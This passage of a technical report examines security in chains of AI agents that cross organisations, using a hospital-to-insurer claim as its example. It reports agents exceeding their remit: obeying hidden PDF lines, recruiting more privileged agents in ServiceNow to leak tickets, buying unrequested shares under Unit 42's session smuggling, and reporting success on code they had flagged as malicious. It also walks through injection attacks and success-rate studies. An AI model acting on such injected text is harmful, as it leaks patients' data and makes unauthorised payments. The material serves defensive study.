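| Data label, such as "medical, do not forward" | Free-form metadata that the receiver may ignore | Missing, unless the tool has a field for it |
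| Session history | Whatever the hospital agent chose to include | Missing |

In *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, Trent (2026) writes that "user identity usually dies" when an A2A handover is followed by an MCP call, because a gateway or agent then calls the tool under its own account. Some gateways add the user's name in an extra header. The payment system can log that name, but can't verify it unless the gateway signs it. Trent advises buyers to ask gateway vendors for an example of the token they send onwards, and to check whether it names both the user and the agent.

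### Each cloud has its own agent identities

The patient agent runs in Google's cloud, where every agent gets a SPIFFE name in its organisation's trust domain and a certificate that lasts 24 hours. Google Cloud binds access tokens for its own services to this certificate. For external tools, the agent fetches an OAuth token or an API key from a Google credential store, so the outside service receives that credential and not the agent's Google name. If the owner deletes the agent and deploys an identical one, the replacement gets a new name, and any partner that had listed the old name would have to update its rules.

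Amazon's AgentCore Identity also gives each agent a workload identity, which AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes as the agent's identity "within the AWS ecosystem". The token that represents this identity is opaque, according to AWS's *get_workload_access_token*, so another company can't read who the agent is from it. AWS keeps OAuth tokens and API keys for third-party services in a vault and releases each one only to the combination of agent and user that obtained it.

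The insurer also has to choose how its agent accepts calls. An AgentCore runtime accepts either requests signed with AWS credentials or JWT bearer tokens, but not both at once. heeki's blog post *Managing credentials and secrets in agentic applications with AgentCore Identity* explains that with AWS signatures, the agent receives no access token from its caller. The caller can name the user in a header instead. Only trusted callers may do this, but the insurance agent still has nothing from the user to check.

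Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity under a "blueprint". A program obtains a token for the blueprint, then exchanges it for one that represents the agent. Trent adds that administrators can stop Entra from issuing an agent a token for a particular MCP server.

None of these identities works in another cloud until somebody there configures the systems to accept it. Products from specialist identity vendors have the same problem because, as Otsuka and colleagues found, their credential formats, trusted authorities and delegation rules are incompatible.

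### Federation lets one domain recognise another's programs

Two SPIFFE trust domains can federate by exchanging trust bundles, which contain the public keys of their issuing authorities. Each domain can then check the other's certificates. Both operators have to agree to this beforehand, and each still needs rules for what the other's programs may do. The SPIFFE project defines federation in its own specifications, which are not IETF standards.

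Microsoft's *Next* (2026) documents a research prototype in which an agent on a Google virtual machine called a budget service in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The call worked as follows:

1. The agent fetched a signed token from Google that contained the number of its Google service account.
2. Entra returned a blueprint token, because an administrator had already registered Google as an issuer and listed that account number.
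3. The agent exchanged the blueprint token for an Entra agent token with the role Budget.Read.
4. It opened a mutual TLS connection using a certificate from its own SPIFFE trust domain. Azure could check the certificate because the two domains exchanged trust bundles every five minutes.
5. A proxy in front of the service checked the certificate, the requested operation, the token and the agent's current risk rating.

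The prototype passed all six test scenarios in April 2026. The agent could read the budget but not submit one, and it lost access when the team removed it from the list of permitted callers or raised its risk rating. It needed no stored password or key for Entra.

Azure's public address for the service ended the TLS connection before it reached the proxy, so the team had to build a private network link between the two clouds. The proxy also rejected every SPIFFE name from a foreign trust domain until the team changed its policy code.

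The test shows that the technology can work across clouds, but Microsoft controlled both trust domains, so it never had to decide whether to trust another organisation. None of the three tokens represented a user. With federation alone, the insurer would know that the hospital agent is calling, but not for which patient.

### Identity chaining carries the user across

Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, address the missing user with two authorisation servers, one on each side of the border. For the claim, the steps would be:

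1. The hospital agent finds out which authorisation server protects the insurance agent.
2. It asks the hospital's own server to exchange the user's token for an authorisation grant, a signed JWT addressed to the insurer's server.
3. The hospital's server checks the request against its policy and returns the grant.
4. The hospital agent presents the grant to the insurer's server.
5. The insurer's server checks the signature and the audience, finds the user in its own records and issues an access token.
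6. The hospital agent calls the insurance agent with this token.

The insurer's server must already have the hospital server's public keys and accept its authority to issue grants. It must refuse the request if it can't identify the user. The same user may be user-4821 at the hospital and member-3307 at the insurer, so one of the servers has to translate the ID.

Both servers may also add, change or remove other fields. In one of the draft's examples, a bank tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but leaves out the type of account. The EUR 120 limit could cross the border in the same way. However, the draft does not define a format for such fields, so the hospital and the insurer would have to agree on one. Otherwise, the insurer's server might ignore the limit and issue a token valid for any amount.

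*OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) states that the second domain then knows who authorised the request and what they were allowed to do. That is true only if the first domain's server is trustworthy and working properly. The insurer sees the hospital server's signature, not the user's, so an attacker who controlled that server could obtain grants for any patient.

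Anyone who steals a grant can also use it, because it is a bearer token. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest making each grant short-lived (60 seconds in their example) and single-use, and authenticating the client that presents it.

This is the most mature of the cross-domain OAuth proposals. The IETF's steering group has approved it as a Proposed Standard, and in late August 2026 version 17 was waiting for the RFC Editor to prepare it for publication. The IETF's file on an earlier version, by Parecki, Schwenkschuster and colleagues (2026), lists implementations from Keycloak, Ping Identity, Okta and Auth0. The Okta and Auth0 entries are for Cross App Access, a narrower version of the method.

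#### Two drafts that could carry the amount

A Transaction Token can contain the signed limit, but it is not allowed to leave the trust domain that issued it. DeCock describes a draft that would let the hospital's authorisation server read such a token, remove internal details and put the rest into a grant for the insurer. The limit would reach the insurer if the server kept it in the grant.

In another draft, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, the payment system refuses an order and returns a signed description of the payment that needs approval. The agents pass this description back unchanged, an authorisation server asks the right person, and the new token covers only the approved payment. In A2A's own approval procedure, each agent can reword the question on its way to the user. Under the draft, a hospital agent that changed EUR 9000 to EUR 120 would invalidate the signature.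 DeCock calls the draft early but important.

### Cross App Access needs a shared login service

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) adapts identity chaining to applications that share an identity provider, such as an employer's login service. The grant is called an ID-JAG, and the method is known as Cross App Access.

1. The user logs in to the first application through the identity provider, which gives the application a signed statement of who logged in.
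2. The application exchanges this statement for an ID-JAG addressed to the second application's authorisation server.
3. That server applies its own rules and exchanges the ID-JAG for an access token.
4. The first application uses the token to call the second.

The second application's server must already trust the identity provider for logins, match that provider's users to local accounts, and recognise the first application as a client. These conditions are often met inside one company, but a hospital and an insurer are less likely to share a login service for patients.

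The user does not approve the connection at the second application. This suits an employer that wants to decide centrally which applications its staff can connect, but it makes an ID-JAG weak evidence that a patient wanted a particular payment.

The method also gets harder with each further hop. An application isn't allowed to reuse an ID-JAG at a different authorisation server, so the next agent needs a new one from an identity provider that the next server trusts. That agent might not have the user's login statement. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that the agent present signed evidence of the delegation chain instead, so that the user needn't log in again. This is an individual draft from June, mainly for applications that share an identity provider.

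A request for an ID-JAG can include an actor token for the agent, but Parecki and colleagues do not define how the identity provider should check it or whether the ID-JAG should name the agent. They warn that a client could combine a valid user token with an unrelated actor token, much as in Chhaya's splicing attack. Their proposal is a working-group draft, and its latest known version, dated 21 May 2026, expired on 22 November.

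### Frameworks and versions add smaller borders

Even inside one cloud, information can disappear between frameworks. LangChain offers agents a persistent memory, CrewAI gives them roles and tasks, and AutoGen organises them as participants in a conversation. An A2A message has no standard field for a CrewAI role or a LangChain memory. If a role limits the hospital agent to validating claims, its message to the insurance agent won't include that limit unless a developer adds it, and even then the limit is an unverified statement.

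In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) studied more than 100 agent applications and concluded that checks within each framework miss violations that span several frameworks. They also note that LangChain and MCP do not track sessions by themselves. A receiver may therefore be unable to tell that five harmless-looking requests belong to the same task.

Different versions of one protocol can cause similar trouble. A2A 1.0 renamed many values that programs written for 0.3 look for. For example, "message/send" became "SendMessage", and the state "completed" became "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED". Ghumare reports that the official software kits have a compatibility mode for 0.3, but they don't all adopt new versions at the same time. The JavaScript kit reached 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification.

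Often the result is just an error. But if the hospital agent is waiting for "completed" and doesn't recognise the new name, it might treat the claim as failed and resend it, and the insurer could pay twice.

A security check can also stop working without raising an error. If a gateway applies a spending rule only to calls named "message/send", a call named "SendMessage" won't trigger it. Ghumare documents the renamed values but no actual cases of skipped checks. Even so, a gateway should refuse any version or operation that its rules don't cover, because this precaution takes little effort.

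### One trust layer across nine frameworks

Rajagopalan and Rao propose adding the same security layer to every framework. Every agent and tool gets its own key pair. An adapter of 200 to 500 lines of code translates each framework's calls into a common signed form, without changes to A2A or MCP. In simplified form, the caller sends its arguments, the identifier of a policy and the signature

*σ* = Sign*<sub>K</sub>*(arguments, policy)

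where *K* is the caller's private key. A small checking program at the receiver verifies the signature, confirms which policy applies and compares the arguments with it. If several policies apply, the call must satisfy all of them. The receiver then signs its result, which a later step can demand as proof that an earlier one took place.

Delegation follows the rule of attenuation, and the receiving agent stays within its existing permissions. The layer also carries the user's identity across frameworks and numbers the calls in a session so that receivers can reject replays.

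The adapters cover A2A, MCP, the OpenAI and Claude interfaces, LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen, LlamaIndex and Haystack. In 174 test cases, the layer blocked every attack without blocking any legitimate operation. It also stopped reconstructions of two real attacks, on OpenAI's Atlas browser and GitHub's MCP server. Both attacks gave an agent hidden instructions to leak credentials. Signing a call took about 0.10 milliseconds and verifying the signature about 0.09. The full check of a local tool call took less than a millisecond, but an optional check by a language model added 150 to 500 milliseconds.

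The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the 174 cases are variations on 11 attack patterns, run on different combinations of frameworks. Rajagopalan, who works at the security company MACAW Security, and Rao also chose both the attacks and the policies. They did not build separate tests for attacks between agents, the category most relevant to a chain, but argue that the layer's design prevents them. In the Atlas test, a policy denied access to files containing credentials, but the layer would not have blocked a hijacked agent that stayed within its policy.

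#### Who runs the registry?

Each receiver checks calls for itself, but it gets the callers' public keys from a shared registry and the rules from a shared policy store, so every party has to trust the same central services. Rajagopalan and Rao's security proof assumes that the registry and the policy store are trustworthy.

An attacker who controlled the registry could replace the hospital agent's public key with their own and sign claims in its name. Every receiver would then accept the forged claims, however carefully it checked them. Rajagopalan and Rao protect the stored policies and logs with hashes that reveal changes, and restrict administrators' access. These measures help against tampering, but somebody still has to decide which key belongs to the hospital's agent.

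Within one company, that is probably acceptable in return for consistent checks, since the company already relies on a central login service. A hospital and an insurer would have to agree on who runs the registry, or each run their own. With two registries, the insurer would again need a reason to trust the hospital's keys. Federation and identity chaining also leave that problem to the organisations.

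## Why can a message from an authenticated agent still be dangerous?

Suppose the hospital and the insurer have solved all of these problems. The insurer has the hospital's keys and receives the user's identity, along with the limit of EUR 120 in a signed field. The insurance agent still has to read the rest of the claim, which the hospital agent wrote. The signature shows who sent the text but not where it came from, and agents take much of their text from documents, web pages and other agents.

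Text in a medical document could reach the insurance agent. For example, someone might upload a treatment report to the hospital as a PDF containing a line that human readers can't see.

1. The hospital agent opens the report to confirm the treatment. Its software extracts all the text, including the hidden line.
2. The line asks for the patient's earlier insurance claims to go to an outside address. The hospital agent's model treats this as part of the job.
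3. The hospital agent has no access to those claims, but the insurance agent does. So the hospital agent adds a request for them to its message, in its own words.
4. It signs the message and sends it.
5. The insurance agent checks the signature, the token and the amount, and finds them all in order.

| Part of the message | Who signed it | Where the content came from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim for EUR 120 | Hospital agent | The user's authorisation |
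| Confirmation of the treatment | Hospital agent | The hospital's records |
| Request to send earlier claims to an outside address | Hospital agent | The hidden line in the PDF |

A filter might have caught the line in the PDF, because instructions to an AI system are out of place in a treatment report. After step 3 they look much less suspicious, since hospitals often ask insurers for information. The EUR 120 limit doesn't help either, because the request isn't for money.

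Current AI assistants still act on hidden text. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a harmless test from November in which Claude and Codex had to write worked answers to an algebra quiz. The page showed five questions and an optional challenge, but one version of the PDF also contained a problem that only software could read. Both assistants solved it, even though they had noticed something odd about the document. This was a small test, and an extra algebra problem is easier to accept than a request for somebody's medical data.

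### A harmless agent recruits a more powerful one

In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested a similar attack on ServiceNow's Now Assist, a platform companies use to run AI agents that handle support tickets and other records. He set up two agents that only an administrator could use. A ticket agent could read and summarise support tickets, and a records agent could also create and change them.

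Costello then created a user with few privileges, who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. When the administrator had the ticket agent process it, the platform brought in the records agent to carry out the instructions. The text of a confidential ticket ended up in the low-privileged user's ticket, where that user could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to email data out of the company.

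ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. Both agents were genuine, and by default they ran with the privileges of the administrator who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the ticket. They were confused deputies, like Hardy's compiler. Restricting the ticket agent to reading and summarising gave little protection, because it could get help from an agent with more powers.

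Three default settings made this possible. The available language models supported "agent discovery", the platform put agents on the same channel into one team, and it made each newly published agent visible to its teammates. ServiceNow told Costello that it intended this behaviour, and it clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Costello found the case alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni sells a product that monitors such behaviour, but ServiceNow confirmed how its platform works, so there is little reason to doubt the result.

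### The reply can be an attack too

In both examples, the harmful text moves down the chain, towards the agent with more authority, but it can also move back up. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this over A2A and named the technique agent session smuggling.

In one demonstration, a financial assistant with access to a user's portfolio asked a malicious research assistant for a briefing on AI market news. Before replying, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another demonstration, the research assistant's extra messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. The news summary then arrived as expected, and an ordinary chat window would have shown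 the user nothing else.

Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself. The protocol lets two agents exchange several messages about one task, which is useful when the receiving agent needs more information. A malicious insurance agent could use the same feature to ask the hospital agent about a patient's other illnesses, and each question could look like part of processing the claim.

When Unit 42 published the technique on 31 October 2025, it had not seen anyone use it in a real attack, and it reported no success rate for its two demonstrations. Unit 42 recommends signed Agent Cards, which would stop an impostor, but notes that they don't prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent.

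### Is "protocol pivoting" a new kind of flaw?

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argues that the combination of MCP and A2A creates a danger of its own. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), from May, describes "a new attack class" in which an attacker gets in through one protocol and exploits the trust between protocols to reach something available only through another. An Internet draft that Mohiuddin published in June, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), divides the attack into four steps:

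1. An injected instruction reaches an agent that uses MCP.
2. The agent calls an MCP tool on an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to another agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first.
4. That other agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

Field evidence followed in October. Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had all fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers after reports from Mohiuddin, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mohiuddin also reported unresolved findings at five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims.

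The flaw is server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker choose where a server sends its requests. Suppose the insurer's payment system has a tool that downloads a receipt from an address the insurance agent supplies. A hijacked agent could supply the address of an internal database instead. The request would then come from the payment system, inside the insurer's network, so the database may well accept it.

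Google's MCP Toolbox cleaned the input it received. But it followed redirects without checking where they led, as Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) explains. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and credited Mohiuddin with finding it. At JPMorgan, one tool checked addresses against a list of allowed domains, while a sister tool fetched any address it received. Stanciuc got that detail, and much of the information about the organisations other than Google, from Mohiuddin.

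Mohiuddin's best argument for a structural problem is that these teams all made the same mistake, though they share no owner or code. Mohiuddin had predicted this in May. Each team assumed, when securing its server, that an agent would send only sensible addresses, and prompt injection makes that assumption unsafe.

However, the case for a new *class* of flaw is weak. Google filed its flaw under server-side request forgery, a standard category older than AI agents, and named a malicious prompt as one way to trigger it. Hardy described the misuse of borrowed authority in 1988. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) had covered weaknesses at the borders between protocols in March, so that focus was not new in May either. Most importantly, the five repairs each concern a single MCP server. They show that a hijacked agent could have misused these servers, but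 not that anyone has carried an attack from MCP through A2A to another agent. Syed uses a more modest term in the June draft, "lateral-movement pattern", and leaves attacks across protocols for further analysis.

The classification matters less to the insurer than the fix, which is to have its payment system check every address it receives, even when the call comes from the insurer's own agent.

### How often does it work?

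The field cases show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, measured the success rate in March 2025 on the AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT frameworks. In each system, several agents worked on a user's request, usually under a coordinating agent that chose which agent acted next. The user asked for the contents of a web page, and the page was malicious.

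In one attack, a page contained text that looked like a technical error report. The agent that read the page passed the report on, and the system tried to solve the supposed problem by running the attacker's code. This happened in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on the framework and coordination method. Three older kinds of prompt injection, which targeted a single agent, worked in at most 1% of trials.

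The results for GPT-4o show that a model's own caution may offer little protection in such a system. When users asked directly for malicious code to run, systems with GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When the attack came through the malicious page, systems with the same model ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the set-up. Triedman and colleagues describe the agents as "laundering the adversary's requests", because each request reached the next agent as output from an agent it trusted.

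Warnings also got lost between agents. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the coordinating agent, which then ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself. It added a comment that nobody should execute the code, but another agent did.

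In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of delivering instructions to install and run malware, using 18 models that were current in July 2025.

| Where the instruction came from | Models that carried it out |
|---|---|
| The user's own prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A poisoned document that the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent, which had read a poisoned document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

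Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and drop safeguards that they apply to people. This conclusion rests on very few models. Only one refused the user and then obeyed another agent, and only three resisted the document but not the agent. The other models mostly failed whatever the source, so their main problem was a general willingness to run malware. Testing models that usually refuse would reveal more about trust between agents.

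#### What newer tests add

Triedman and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, all now several generations old. The models in the Lupinacci study are also well over a year old, so neither set of percentages is a good estimate for a chain built today.

But the problem persists. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in a web browser. In September, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. Overall, 31.2% of injections succeeded, but the rate was 43% for those that arrived through a tool's output. Two thirds of the agents could be made to exceed their remit in at least one way, despite safeguards in their instructions.

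Nandy's four defences together reduced the overall rate to 4.2% of attempts. One of them, signing messages and tracking where their content came from, cut injection between agents by 91%. The tracking is essential because a hijacked agent's signature is still valid.

#### How far does injected text travel?

Nandy breaks the figures down by type of attack, not by number of hops. The closest evidence on hops is a 2024 test by Lee and Tiwari, who used injected text with instructions for each agent to copy it into its own output. According to Triedman and colleagues, this text led systems using GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

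A simple calculation shows what might happen in a longer chain. If every agent independently passes the instruction on with probability *q*, the chance that it survives *n* hops is

*P<sub>n</sub>* = *q<sup>n</sup>*

If agents failed independently, with *q* = 0.8, about half of the instructions would survive three hops, and a long chain would be safer than a short one. But agents that use the same model will probably fail on the same text. The probability may also rise after the first hop, once an agent has turned a strange line in a PDF into an ordinary request, or fall if an agent accidentally drops the instruction while summarising its input. Until someone measures the probability at each hop, the insurer shouldn't rely on a long chain for protection.

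### Position in the chain is no reason to trust content

The insurance agent should therefore treat the free text in the hospital agent's message as cautiously as a PDF from a stranger. The hospital agent should do the same with the insurer's reply, and the payment system with the insurance agent's calls. Syed would require every MCP server to treat all tool-call arguments as untrusted, because injected text may have influenced the model that chose them. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, gives the same advice about messages from other agents and adds that sensitive actions need their own authorisation.

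In the example, an authenticated agent requested the patient's earlier claims, but the user authorised only a reimbursement of up to EUR 120. The insurance agent therefore has no permission to send the claims history anywhere. Ordinary software should check the request against the user's authorisation, since a language model that reads the request could be manipulated by its wording.

The ServiceNow case also suggests separating agents that read outside documents from agents with powerful tools. Costello recommends dividing agents into teams, each with only the agents needed for one task, and having a human review any change to records or outgoing email before an agent makes or sends it. A chain can't separate them completely, because the hospital agent has to read the report and the insurance agent has to act on the claim. But the hospital agent could send the treatment code, date and amount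 in fixed fields, with no free text. The hidden line would then have no obvious way to reach the insurer, although a hijacked hospital agent could still enter false values in those fields.

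## Which checks on an agent's output work, and what gets past them?

Suppose the hospital agent sends only a short form but, because of a bug or a hijacking, enters a false amount. The user authorised at most EUR 120, and the insurance agent receives this:

```
{
  "claim": 7731,
  "beneficiary": "user-4821",
  "treatment": "physiotherapy",
  "amount": 9000.00,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "notes": "Treatment confirmed by the clinic."
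}
```

The signature and the token are valid, but the insurance agent can still check the form of the message, compare its values with other records, look for suspicious wording, trace where each value came from, or ask a person. Only some of these checks would catch the claim.

### A schema check accepts the claim

A schema lists the fields a message must contain and the type of value each may hold. This claim has the required fields, and 9000.00 is a valid amount in a known currency, so it passes. The insurer could add a maximum to the schema, but it would have to be high enough to allow claims for operations as well as physiotherapy.

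A schema does limit what else an attacker can send. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of data by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no field carries one bit, and a field with *k* permitted values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits. An amount of up to EUR 10,000, counted in cents, has about a million possible values, or 20 bits. That is too little for an instruction to email somebody's medical file, but enough for a wrong price. The notes field has no such limit. The insurer should remove that field if possible, and reject any message with fields the schema doesn't list.

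### A business rule rejects it, given the right number to compare

A business rule is ordinary code that compares a value with something the organisation already knows. Under a rule that a claim must not exceed the authorised amount, the insurance agent refuses this claim, whether a bug, a dishonest operator or a hidden instruction produced the number.

As in the A2A experiment, the comparison is useless if the hospital agent can rewrite the limit too. The insurer should take the limit from the user's signed authorisation or, failing that, from its own records. A price list with a maximum of EUR 150 for physiotherapy would stop this claim, but not a claim for EUR 145 or one for a session the patient missed.

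#### Progent's rules for tool calls

Writing rules for every possible task takes a lot of work. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write them and ordinary software enforce them. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions. In simplified form, a rule for the insurer's payment tool could be:

```
allow pay_claim when claim == 7731
  and beneficiary == "user-4821"
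  and amount <= 120
```

Before every tool call, Progent checks the rules that forbid calls, then the rules that allow them. It blocks any call that matches no rule, such as a payment of EUR 9000 when no rule covers that amount.

An agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs another tool. The language model can then propose a new policy. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent adopts the new policy *P*′ automatically only if

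*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

This applies the attenuation rule to one agent over time. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the updated policy with the previous one. An update that widens the policy needs approval, as 6% of updates did in the tests.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, the software automatically approved every wider policy to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. In a system with a coordinating agent and six specialists, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had worked without it.

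A retest with a much weaker model showed greater drawbacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the agent completed only 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for a security vendor whose products use the same general approach, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate these drawbacks.

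Progent has a further problem in an agent chain because it assumes that the request it starts from is honest. For the insurance agent, that request is the hospital agent's message, and a model that writes a policy from this message would allow EUR 9000. To prevent this, the insurer can enter the user's signed limit as a fixed rule that the generated rules can't override.

### Classifiers and second models may see nothing wrong

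A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here harmless text and attempted prompt injection. It would find no instruction in the altered claim, because the hidden line was in a document at the hospital and only its result, the number 9000, reached the insurer.

Even when an attack contains an instruction to detect, classifiers still do badly against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that such attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested, whose original evaluations had reported rates near zero. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary application code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

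Classifiers also raise false alarms. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with three classifiers on AgentDojo, and all three missed attacks and often flagged harmless text. An insurer can use a classifier to remove crude attacks, but shouldn't let a payment depend on it.

The insurer could instead ask a second language model whether the claim looks right. How well this works depends on what the second model gets to read. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four models on telling correct values in tool calls from wrong ones, using a score on which 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The models scored between 40 and 49 when the source of a value was buried in the agent's history, and all four scored above 98 when the source was shown to them directly.

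So the insurer would have to show the second model the authorised amount, and then one line of ordinary code can compare the two numbers with less computation. A second model is more useful for questions of wording, such as whether a doctor's letter describes the treatment on the claim. *ToolFence* (2026) gives its model a label for each value in a tool call, showing whether it came from the user, a particular tool or the agent's own model. It also tells the model to refuse when in doubt.

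### A provenance check follows each value back to its source

Provenance is the record of where a value came from. A provenance check establishes that a payment amount of EUR 9000 came from, say, an invoice, then applies a rule about whether invoices may set payment amounts. It doesn't test whether the amount is too high.

#### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known system of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It uses two language models. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The quarantined model reads untrusted documents but has no tools. If the hospital agent used CaMeL, its program for the claim might be:

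```
invoice = read_invoice(7731)
amount = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", invoice)
submit_claim(beneficiary="user-4821", amount=amount)
```

An interpreter, the software that runs this program, does the tracking:

1. It reads the invoice and attaches a label with two parts, the invoice's source and the people who may read it.
2. It passes the invoice to the quarantined model. A hidden line in the invoice makes this model answer 9000 instead of 120.
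3. It gives the answer the invoice's label, because the answer was computed from the invoice.
4. Before it calls submit_claim, it passes the tool's name, the values and their labels to a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call.

The hidden line can't add a step to the program, such as emailing the patient's file, because the privileged model never reads the invoice. It can only change a value. To stop that, the policy has to cover the amount. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable rule for payments: neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. The paper's extension to CaMeL checks such rules against the whole program before any tool runs, so an agent doesn't fail halfway through a task.

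Under this rule, however, CaMeL would also block a legitimate claim for EUR 120, because that amount comes from the invoice too. The hospital could instead take the amount from the user's authorisation, or take it from the invoice and add a business rule that compares it with the authorised maximum. The second option is probably better for medical claims, because the final price is often lower than the maximum.

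#### How FIDES combines labels

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people or organisations that may read the data. When an agent computes something from two inputs, the result is trusted only if both inputs are, and only those who may read both inputs may read the result. For the hospital agent, this could look as follows:

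| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| User's authorisation | Trusted | Patient, hospital, insurer |
| Doctor's notes | Untrusted | Patient, hospital |
| Message that draws on both | Untrusted | Patient, hospital |

FIDES then applies two main policies. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and every value that matters are trusted. An agent may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second policy would stop the message in the table from reaching the insurer, which protects the patient if the notes describe an unrelated illness.

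The agent's conversation has a label too. If its model reads an untrusted invoice, everything it decides afterwards is untrusted, and it can no longer make payments. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with a variable name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or ask a quarantined model a question about them. It can also open the variable, but it then loses its trusted status. CaMeL doesn't offer this last option because its program is written before any data arrives.

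FIDES and CaMeL mainly track data that moves directly from one value to another. Suppose a program sets the amount to 9000 if the invoice contains the word "surgery" and to 120 otherwise. The program copies no number from the invoice, but whoever wrote the invoice still controls the result. FIDES isn't designed to prevent this indirect influence, and CaMeL's interpreter misses some cases of it.

Knowing where content came from also doesn't show that the user has permitted what the agent does with it. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) points out that content from an approved source may still go to a recipient the user never approved.

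#### Labels get lost between agents

CaMeL is designed for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of three agents that each used it. One read a database, one sent messages, and a coordinating agent gave the other two their tasks. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

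The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly treated this text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it trusted the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, that this weakness exists in any system of this type with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source. Protecting each agent separately is therefore not enough.

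Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts:

```
ask_insurance_agent(
  message="Reimburse the attached claim.",
  variables={"claim": 7731, "amount": amount, "notes": notes}
)
```

The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the message. The interpreter blocks any request whose message depends on a tool's output. The labels stay attached to the variables as they move.

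This works if the same interpreter runs every agent. A hospital and an insurer would each run their own, and the insurer can't confirm that the hospital's labels are true, even if the hospital signs them. The insurer should therefore mark everything in the claim as untrusted except what it can verify for itself, such as the user's signature on the authorisation. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed properly specifies who assigns the first label when data passes between organisations. They add that FIDES treats data as trusted if somebody forgot to label it.

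#### Security is nearly perfect, but agents complete fewer tasks

The table shows published results with and without each system. It includes *SPA* (2026), which applies similar labels to agents that keep data between requests. The results come from different models, so the table isn't a ranking.

| System | Successful attacks, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, one agent | None with CaMeL, for the attacks it is meant to stop | 84% → 77% |
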